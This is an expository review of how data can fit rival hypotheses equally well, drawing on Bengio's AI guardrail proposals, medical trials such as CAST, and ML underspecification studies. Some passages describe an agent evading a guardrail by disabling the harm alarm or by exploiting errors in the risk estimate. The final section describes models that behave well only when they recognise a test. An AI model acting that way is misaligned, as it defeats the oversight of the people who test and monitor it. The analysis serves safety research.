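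The sampler that Deleu and colleagues built, which constructs a graph arrow by arrow, is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. In *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), Younis, Viviano and colleagues report that a single GFlowNet often misses some modes of a complicated distribution. More computing power has limited effect, because the extra samples come from the same, possibly biased network and tend to rediscover known modes. Random exploration doesn't necessarily fix this. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates how a network trained with occasional random moves can sample too often from a region it already approximates well, while misrepresenting other regions of high probability.

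Researchers have several partial remedies. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes methods that train the network on examples from a separate, more exploratory search, which can improve its coverage. Younis and colleagues train up to 64 networks and divide the space among them. On test grids with six landscapes, adding networks kept revealing new modes without requiring more evaluations, whereas spreading one network's training over more machines stopped helping. The smaller groups had therefore missed modes. Researchers can count the modes of a test grid, but they have no such list to check a guardrail's sample against when it is in use.

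Bengio also wants the system to consider every theory in the human record, so that it could miss only theories that people have missed too. This would probably protect the plant, because the system could get the pump-needed hypothesis from any handbook on cooling, but it would not help with a rival that nobody has formulated.

### Harm that occurred and harm on record

Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of equivalent hypotheses that could arise in almost any guardrail that learns about harm from records. The hypotheses differ only in whether the harm variable in the data means that harm occurred or that the system recorded harm.

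At the plant, the log might come from an overheating alarm. One hypothesis is that harm means a logged overheat, and the other is that harm means the overheating itself. While the alarm works, the log shows an overheat exactly when the machinery overheats, so both hypotheses predict the same data and their odds stay at the prior odds. They disagree about disabling the alarm, which would make harm impossible under the first hypothesis but prevent nothing under the second. An agent could therefore satisfy a guardrail that uses only the first hypothesis by seeking situations where harm isn't recorded.

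Once the alarm fails, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the machinery overheats and the alarm stays silent. The log has no entry for that hour, as the "recorded" hypothesis predicted, whereas the "occurred" hypothesis predicted one. The odds move towards "recorded", perhaps by a lot, and each further silent failure tends to move them further.

The guardrail has to act before the first failure. As α shrinks towards zero, the probability approaches 1 that the candidate set will contain both hypotheses for as long as the recording works. If the "occurred" hypothesis also counts tampering with the record as harm, the worst-case rule can block the first attempt. This requires the "occurred" hypothesis to be on the list from the start, since a list with only the "recorded" hypothesis would give no reason to protect the alarm.

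### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, a gambling game with ten actions called arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and each reward also includes random noise. All 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings have the same prior, and the agent updates its beliefs after every reward. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Without an explosion, an episode ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

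The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds:

- The first knew the hidden string and used the true risk. It nearly eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 10% explosions were common, which is unsurprising, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time.
- Averaging over the posterior prevented explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
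- The worst-case rule of Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α near 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α near 0 it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe and earned little. In between, it performed much like averaging.
- The rule of Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the worst-case rule with a low α, although the problem violated its assumptions.

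In a separate run without any blocking, the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem requires. At large α, though, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%, and the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. The theorem guarantees little at such values of α, because the true string has a prior of 1 in 1,024 and a 95% guarantee therefore requires α below about 0.00005.

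The experiment did not test what happens when a rival is missing. The computer drew the hidden string from the same 1,024 strings that the guardrail considered, few enough to calculate exactly without a sampler. Two strings might fit all the payments so far and disagree about an untried arm, but the guardrail always considered both. A test of the missing-rival problem would delete the true string, or a whole family of strings, from the guardrail's list before the episode began.

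The results also show that a small α can make the rule over-cautious. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems, noting that however large the data set, some simple hypothesis consistent with it may predict harm from a harmless action. The pump log has a second empty cell, for the pump on high at low load. The log would therefore perfectly fit the hypothesis that overcooling causes condensation, which ruins the motor. A worst-case rule with a small enough α would then forbid both changes to the pump. Raising α removes far-fetched hypotheses, but it also removes true ones with low priors. Since the log can't separate them, the verdict depends on the priors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent, which would supply data against needlessly alarming hypotheses.

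They also ask how to prevent the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Missing rivals make such exploitation harder to prevent. If the agent is trained to find high-reward actions that the guardrail allows, it may come to favour actions whose dangers none of the candidate hypotheses predict.

### Safety relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation LawZero, has since developed a broader safety argument. It proposes a network that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language and can also serve as a guardrail. The network learns to approximate the posterior given a fixed body of data, which separates observed facts from claims people made. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to have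 no goals of its own.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and the factor by which training could increase that share. The authors argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. For illustration, if each of 10,000 safety judgements had an independent 1% chance of erring in the dangerous direction, the chance of all of them doing so would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the authors concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

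The manager's proposal could go wrong without any coordination, through one honest estimate based on uninformative data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

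A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, as calculated from the posterior. If the posterior puts the risk of the pump proposal at 1%, a predictor that approves it isn't dangerous in this sense, no matter how often overheating follows. The paper relies on a separate assumption that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, and its authors say that designers must check or assume this for each kind of harm and each deployment. That condition also uses the posterior's own probability of harm, so satisfying it would not reveal a hazard to which the posterior wrongly assigns a low probability.

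In principle, the ideal posterior has no missing rivals. The authors require the class of causal models to contain at least one correct model, and they defend this requirement by allowing descriptions of any length in language, mathematics or code. A working system can consider only a few of these possibilities. In the proposed design, one component suggests a small set of relevant statements, and the predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. If that component never suggests that the pump matters at high load, the average may leave out the danger. The authors expect overconfident answers to become rare among the questions that arise in use, but not to disappear. They compare the remaining cases to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions.

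Requiring every future variable to share its causal mechanism, meaning the rule that computes it from its causes, with some past variable doesn't solve the problem. The requirement is meant to make predictions about the future depend on what the system has learned about causes from past data. It excludes a hypothesis on which pumps start to work differently tomorrow. It doesn't exclude either of the pump hypotheses, since under each of them a single unchanging rule has always governed the machinery. The requirement keeps the rule the same in past and future hours, but it doesn't ensure that the past hours include every combination of load and pump setting.

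## How often past data have misled people about a new action

The pump log shows that a rival hypothesis can go unnoticed when an explanation fits the data perfectly, but the example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. To find out, we need to look at fields where people settled on an explanation of past data, acted on it, and later ran a randomised experiment. Such an experiment assigns the action at random, so whatever used to prompt the action no longer affects who receives it. Medicine has a long record of such experiments, including one that is similar to the manager's situation.

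### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, which are early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When hospitals introduced continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, doctors watched for these beats as possible warning signs of a fatal rhythm. They did so for two decades without empirical evidence, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

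In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) analysed 24-hour recordings from 430 heart attack survivors, 63 of whom died of heart disease in the year after the attack. About a quarter of the patients had ten or more premature beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the others. Drugs could satisfactorily control about 90% of the frequent or repetitive beats.

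Two hypotheses fit these records. The beats may trigger fatal rhythms, or they may be a marker of underlying disease (Scorza and Santangeli, 2026, *Premature ventricular contractions*). Suppressing them should save lives if they are a trigger, but do no good if they are only a marker. Bigger and colleagues found that the beats predicted death even after allowing for other risk factors. This could happen even if the beats are only a marker, because no set of measurements captures all the damage to a heart, and the beats could reflect some of the damage that the other measurements miss.

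The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested the effect of suppressing premature heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

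| | On either drug (730 patients) | On placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the beats themselves had caused all the extra risk that Bigger and colleagues measured, suppressing them would have divided the death rate by about 2.6, leaving 8 or 9 deaths among the 730 patients on the drugs. If the beats were only a marker and the drugs did nothing else, there would have been about 22 deaths. The comparison is rough because the two studies enrolled different patients, but the actual number of deaths, 56, is far above both predictions.

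The marker hypothesis explains why suppression didn't help, but not the extra deaths, which the drugs presumably caused. Doctors had some warning of this. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that the official labelling included the risk that the drugs could worsen the heart's rhythm in some cases. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* cites safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to this effect, particularly in patients with heart disease.

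Doctors could have considered the rival hypothesis before CAST, but many gave it too little weight, so CAST is not a clear case of a missing rival. Bigger and colleagues had pointed out in 1982 that no definitive trial had shown whether suppression reduced deaths, and they discussed how to design one. By Maloney's account, the deaths surprised even the board that monitored the trial. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the news became public, though not all of them for this purpose.

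More records of treated patients might have strengthened the mistake. In CAST and its successor, patients whose abnormal heartbeats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, after adjustment for other differences. A doctor comparing these groups could have concluded that suppression was saving lives. CAST avoided this error by giving a placebo to some of the patients whose beats a drug could suppress.

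The successor, CAST-II, tested moricizine against placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the organisers tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. The trial ended early because deaths and cardiac arrests were more common on the drug. The preliminary report warned that nobody knew whether its findings applied to other patients, yet *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied them to many other forms of heart disease without direct evidence.

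### Established treatments that fail in trials

To find out how common such failures are, we need a count that includes the treatments that worked. For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched the original articles in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They were looking for medical reversals, meaning practices in use that proved no better than an earlier or lesser treatment in a randomised trial. Of 3,017 trials of a medical practice, 1,644 tested an established one. The reviewers counted 396 reversals, or 24% of those 1,644.

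This count includes useless practices as well as harmful ones, and chance could account for many of the reversals. If all 1,644 practices worked and every trial had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, about 330 trials would still have missed it. The 209 reversals that a systematic review of trials confirmed are more dependable, and they make up 13% of the 1,644. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. That is also 13%, though systematic reviews had confirmed only 20 of the 64.

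These rates depend on which practices were included. Researchers have more reason to test a treatment they doubt, which would push the rates up. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also note that editors' decisions about what to publish could have affected their list. They counted a practice as established even if doctors used it only intermittently, as long as guidelines recommended it or there was evidence of its use outside trials.

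Neither review sorts the reversals by cause, but the examples in the 2019 paper show that the causes differ. Some examples resemble the empty cell in the pump log. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although trials in recent stroke patients were lacking. When researchers ran one, clots formed in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more adverse events. In another example, two common antidepressants did no better than placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease. The reviewers suggest this may be because depression has different mechanisms in these patients, which would be a real rival explanation.

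Doctors delivered chemotherapy directly to the liver in the hope of getting a higher dose to the tumours there. A systematic review found that tumours responded more often but patients did not live longer, so tumour response was a poor guide to survival, as arrhythmia suppression was in CAST.

Other reversals may not show that people were wrong about what an action does. In a trial of annual mammograms from about the age of 40, breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group. The confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so a useful benefit is compatible with the result. In a trial used as evidence against the sleeping pill zopiclone, only 16 patients took the drug and 12 took a placebo.

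### Predicting trial results from patient records

Counts of reversals show which treatments failed, but not what a careful analysis of past data would have predicted. Researchers can check this with target trial emulation. They apply a trial's entry rules, treatments and outcomes to existing patient records, adjust for differences between the treatment groups, and compare their estimate with the trial's result.

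A project called RCT-DUPLICATE imitated 32 randomized trials using three American databases of insurance claims, and Shirley Wang and colleagues published the results in 2023. Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* that the project chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose treatments, entry rules and main outcomes could be found in claims. The correlation between the estimates from claims and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For the 16 trials that the project imitated most closely, it was 0.93.

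Less selective evidence looks worse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies, nearly all of drugs, and found a correlation of 0.58. How often the two methods agreed depends on the measure:

- In 79% of pairs, the difference between the estimates was within the range expected from chance, meaning less than 1.96 times its standard error.
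- In 69%, the estimate from the records fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
- In 50%, both studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

The 50% is less bad than it sounds, because two unbiased studies that each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect will both detect it only 64% of the time. The 79% is easier to interpret. If both studies in each pair estimated the same quantity without bias, about 5% of pairs would still fall outside the range. The actual share was 21% of all pairs, and 13% of the 62 pairs with the closest imitation. Subtracting the 5% leaves roughly 8% to 16% that need an explanation other than chance. The true figure could be higher, because small studies have margins of error wide enough to hide a real disagreement.

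Results in cancer were similar. *Target trial emulation in oncology* examined 21 emulations, of which 15 agreed with the trial they emulated on the second of these measures and 12 on the third. The 9 that agreed on both reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's entry rules, compared with 52% for the rest.

Some disagreements arise because researchers used the records to study a slightly different question from the trial's. When Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE comparisons, three differences in design explained much of the variation: treatment started in hospital, where claims don't record it; patients had to stop an existing medicine on joining the trial; or the drug took a long time to work. In the 2026 review, two emulations that used records from US veterans and Medicare disagreed with the trial. In those records 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in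 the trial.

Past data have also misled people because of faulty analysis. An analysis that used Swedish records to emulate a trial called IDEAL matched the trial's result. Traditional analyses found the reverse association because they handled time and survival in ways that introduced bias. Correcting them required no new hypothesis about the disease.

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that mismatched designs cause most of the disagreement, not an inherent weakness in observational data. Their regression gives this limited support, since the three features in its final model explained only about 10% of the variation. Unrecorded differences between patients, a common source of rival hypotheses, could explain part of the rest.

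The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, since they carried out all the emulations after the trials had appeared, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on observational studies that came out before the corresponding trials, which is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to act. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated the effects of treatment, by a factor of 1.31 for mortality.

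### Advertisements and website changes

Advertisers face a similar problem because they often advertise more where they expect high demand. Strong sales after a campaign may mean that the advertisements worked or that the firm forecast demand correctly. Most firms still rely on observational data, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). This review quotes Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects."

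These researchers had unusually good access to data. In *Close Enough?*, a later comparison of the two approaches, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) disclose that Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked for Facebook three hours a week so that they could use its data, and that Moakler was an employee of its owner, Meta. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) takes another approach, predicting a campaign's effect from past experiments.

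The advertising work mainly shows that confounding can remain even with rich data. It doesn't measure how often actions were harmful, because an overestimate of an advertisement's effect counts as an error even when the advertisement was worth running.

Online experiments measure how often a new action fails to have the effect people expected. A software team builds a feature it expects to help, then shows it to a random selection of users. In slides on experiments at Microsoft, Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of ideas had a significant positive effect, a third made no significant difference, and a third had a significant negative effect. Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* puts the success rate lower, at about 10–20%, for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which developers had already optimised.

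Chance explains little of the harmful third, because only about 2.5% of changes would appear harmful in the usual 5% significance test if none had any effect. But a failed feature isn't necessarily evidence that a rival hypothesis fitted the past data. Teams may choose a feature by intuition, without a model of how users behave, and a good idea may fail because of bad programming. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* concludes that ranking ideas in advance may work less well than most people believe. Teams also underestimate ideas. Nobody recognised the value of the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history, which raised revenue by 12%, until it was tested.

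Most of the effects are also small. Based on thousands of experiments, Kohavi assumes that the effects of changes at Bing on sessions per user have a standard deviation of 0.25%, so about 95% of changes would move that metric by less than half a percent in either direction. Success rates also depend on how ideas are selected, since Kohavi expects features that a competitor has already tested and released to succeed more often.

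### What range the figures support

The three rates count different failures, and two of them concern actions that many people had already taken.

| Kind of action | Taken before? | Failure rate | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established treatment, tested in a leading journal | Yes | 13–24% | No better than an earlier or lesser treatment |
| Treatment whose effect researchers estimate from records | Yes | 13–21% | Estimate and trial differ by more than the usual margin for chance |
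| New software feature at Microsoft | Usually not | About 33% | Significant negative effect |

For medical treatments already in use, these figures support a failure rate of very roughly one in eight to one in four. Rival explanations must account for only some of those failures, because the figures also include failures caused by chance, mismatched designs and poor analysis. None of the sources separates these causes, so they can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often a failure was due to a rival explanation that had been missed.

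These findings are even less informative about an action that nobody has taken. Emulation is possible only because some patients in the records received each treatment, whereas the pump log has no hours when the load was high and the pump was on low. Software features are often new, but their developers can withdraw them quickly and the harm is usually slight. In experiments with trained models, researchers can count more directly how often hypotheses that fit equally well disagree, but the conditions are artificial.

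The manager therefore can't use any of these rates as the probability that the pump-needed hypothesis is true. But the rates do show that wide use and a plausible explanation are weak reasons to dismiss the risk of a wrong prediction.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have debated the broader question of whether our best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that they do. Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating its competitors, but this leads to the truth only if the true theory was among the candidates. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they accepted. Unless today's scientists are much better at imagining alternatives, they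 are probably missing some too.

One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Later biologists took up that idea, so it was not a contrived rival like the hypothesis that a demon fakes all the evidence.

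In *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2008), Anjan Chakravartty replies that an unconceived theory need not threaten the parts of the present theory that explain its success, since the new theory may keep them. This defends scientific knowledge in general better than it defends a particular action. For example, the pump-needed hypothesis makes every successful prediction that the pump-irrelevant hypothesis makes, but it reverses the conclusion about the manager's proposal.

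Michael Devitt argues in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (2011) that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has answered that peer review and large research grants may make modern scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives. Neither argument establishes how often scientists miss alternatives. Stanford's cases concern fundamental theories, and a few historical episodes can show that scientists sometimes miss alternatives, but not how many theories had no alternatives to miss.

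In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenge the idea that rival theories that make the same predictions will always do so. What scientists can observe changes as instruments improve. As scientists learn more, they also revise the background assumptions that theories need to yield predictions. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later, so a finding that they are equivalent holds only for a particular state of knowledge.

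Laudan and Leplin add that evidence can favour one of two equivalent theories indirectly. If a broader theory implies a hypothesis, evidence for that theory from other cases also supports the hypothesis. For example, an engineer could use measurements on other machines that support general laws of heat transfer. Those laws may favour the hypothesis that the pump is needed, even though the log does not.

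In reply, André Kukla argued that every theory may have an equivalent rival at any given time, even if each equivalence is temporary. Stanford's argument requires only temporary equivalences, as long as new ones keep arising.

New instruments have helped researchers study premature heartbeats but have not settled whether the beats cause harm or reveal hidden disease in people with no known heart disease. Scorza and Santangeli describe a 2012 meta-analysis of eight studies, in which people with the beats had 1.72 times the odds of death or ischaemic heart disease. The only one of these studies to begin with heart ultrasound and exercise tests, which can detect hidden disease, found no worse outcomes, as expected if the beats are a marker of hidden disease rather than a cause of harm. But a later study of 1,139 people over 65, which also began with ultrasound, found a 31% higher risk of death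 in the quarter with the most frequent beats than in the quarter with the fewest. In heart attack survivors, doctors had been treating the beats for about twenty years before CAST showed the effect of suppressing them with these drugs.

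## How often equally good trained models diverge

Researchers can produce rival hypotheses by training models, whereas medical trials and software experiments usually test an explanation that people already hold. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Some of the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order, so a second run gives a different model. Researchers can train a hundred models that score alike on familiar data and then count how often the models disagree about something new.

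### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Their first example is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person stays infectious for D days on average and infects β others a day while nearly everybody is still susceptible. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

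Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 fit that rate equally well. In a city of a million people, the predicted peak is about 300,000 people infected at once in the first case and about 15,000 in the second. The predicted effect of an intervention also differs. If the city halves contacts between people, β halves. In the first case infections keep growing, at 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 a day, but in the second the rate becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 a day and the epidemic dies out.

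When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the result depended on the value of D from which the fitting started. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside evidence, such as how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

The researchers then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

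The spread in accuracy between the copies is more informative here than the fall, because it suggests that the training photographs left open how to handle pixelation and that the seed determined it. If the copies had all learned the same wrong rule from the photographs, they should have failed in much the same way.

The study found the same pattern in other fields, though not always as strongly:

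- One hundred language models rated the similarity of sentences about equally well, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They differed widely in how far they linked occupations with gender. The correlation between those links and women's actual share of each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
- Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, accuracy in British people was only weakly related to accuracy in other people, with a rank correlation of 0.135.
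- Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions also varied more on some skin types, but chance could explain most of that.

### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen had already reported a more dramatic case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same general knowledge of English and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On familiar kinds of sentence, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

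The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentences that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as following from any other that contains all its words. A model that relies on it can do well on ordinary sentences, but will wrongly label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies that scored 0% had followed the shortcut every time, and even the best copy did not reliably distinguish subject from object.

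Later work suggests that the copies had learned different strategies. If we picture every setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the model's error as the height of the ground, training moves the model downhill. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies relying on the shortcut lay in one valley and those making some use of grammar lay in another.

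Picking the copy with the best score on familiar data would probably not have helped. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 1,000 copies of BERT, of the same size, on a different language task. The copies' error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but with unlimited test data it would have been only about 0.21 points. The top 15% of copies on one set of held-out examples beat the average on another set by just 0.09 points. For a larger version of BERT, though, most of the variation would have remained with unlimited test data, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points. Small differences in score are therefore sometimes luck, and even when they aren't, they don't show which strategy a model has learned.

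### When every copy learns the same rule

A reviewer who retrained BERT several times would notice that the copies disagree about swapped sentences. The reviewer would get no such warning if every copy learned the same rule, as happened in the newest of these experiments, which Khanzadeh and colleagues ran to illustrate their theorem about the limits of learning without intervention.

Each image in the experiment shows three handwritten digits in coloured ink. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer: it selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right by using the digits' shapes, as the researchers intended, or the colour of the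 ink.

They trained ordinary image networks on between 100 and 60,000 such images. With 300 or more, the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its ink or swapping it for a digit of the other size in the same ink, and compared the networks' answers with the shape rule. They repeated the experiment with some digits in a random hue between green and red. These are the error rates on edited images, averaged over three training runs.

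| Training images | Ink always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random hue | 1 digit in 10 has a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

In the first column, 60 times as much data made no difference to the networks' error rate. The shape rule and the ink rule give different answers on 26.6% of the edits, which is almost exactly that rate, so the networks must have been following the ink. The error rate is an average over three runs, and it is so close to the maximum for a network that follows the ink that all three runs must have learned the ink rule. The three networks would have agreed on nearly every edit, and a reviewer could easily have been reassured by their agreement.

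The other two columns represent a plant whose operators occasionally forget to change the pump. The error rate seems to depend on the number of exceptions. Each image has three digits, so there are about 300 exceptions in 10,000 images when one digit in 100 has a random hue, and also in 1,000 images when one in 10 does. The error rates are 23.7% and 22.6%, respectively. The error fell below 10% only when there were thousands of exceptions.

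A reviewer who chose by held-out score would have picked the wrong network. With 60,000 training images, the networks in the first column made no errors on held-out images, while those in the last column got 0.4% of them wrong. But the networks with the perfect score were about eight times as likely to break the intended rule on an edited image.

Changing the type of model can reveal a disagreement that retraining does not. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to train a neural network and a model made of decision trees to predict ten-year survival. With everything else about the patient held fixed, the two models gave very different curves for the relationship between cancer stage and survival. Both also departed from doctors' expectation that survival never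 improves as the stage gets worse. The researchers were able to build doctors' expectations into a model without making its predictions less accurate. Those expectations were therefore compatible with accurate prediction, but training the original models to predict survival had not produced them.

### Right orbits, wrong forces

In the ink experiment, the researchers knew both rules in advance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which rule a model had learned for predicting planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. Either account can predict the rest of an undisturbed orbit. If the sun's mass changed, the two predictions would differ, because Newton's law would account for the change while the old ellipse would no longer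 match the planet's path.

In one study, researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further on some of the correct forces and had it predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. When software searched for the formula that best described these predictions, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance. The same method recovered the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly.

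This result is a little further from the manager's problem than the ink experiment. Predicting the force was a new task for the network, and its errors show that it did not carry Newton's law over to that task. They don't show what it would have predicted if somebody had disturbed an orbit. Vafa and colleagues report a related finding in networks trained to play the board game Othello. A network's reconstruction of the board often had the wrong pieces, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Training to predict the next move does little to teach a network to distinguish two such boards.

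Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, have since shown that a design choice can determine what the network learns. They simplified the task, used exact coordinates instead of dividing space into bins, and added noise to the network's inputs during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

- With two past positions, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost exactly (R² about 0.999).
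- With 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9), but could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998).

The network that used 100 positions made the more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. Anyone choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the network that fitted curves. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network would cope with situations far outside its training, but they didn't test this. They also relied on reading quantities from the networks' activity, which, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, does not prove that a network uses those quantities.

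### Models that recognise a test

An important pair of rival hypotheses in AI safety has the same structure. One is that a model is well behaved, and the other is that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the model recognises every test, both hypotheses give the same probability to every test result, so more tests can't distinguish them. But they make different predictions about what the model will do in use, when it is not being tested.

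Few models will recognise every test, and the tests they fail to recognise are the informative ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will take about 100 out of 1,000 tests to be real and fail about five of them. An evaluator would estimate a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in use. If the model recognises 99% of tests, it will take only about ten to be real, and there is a 60% chance that it will pass all of them.

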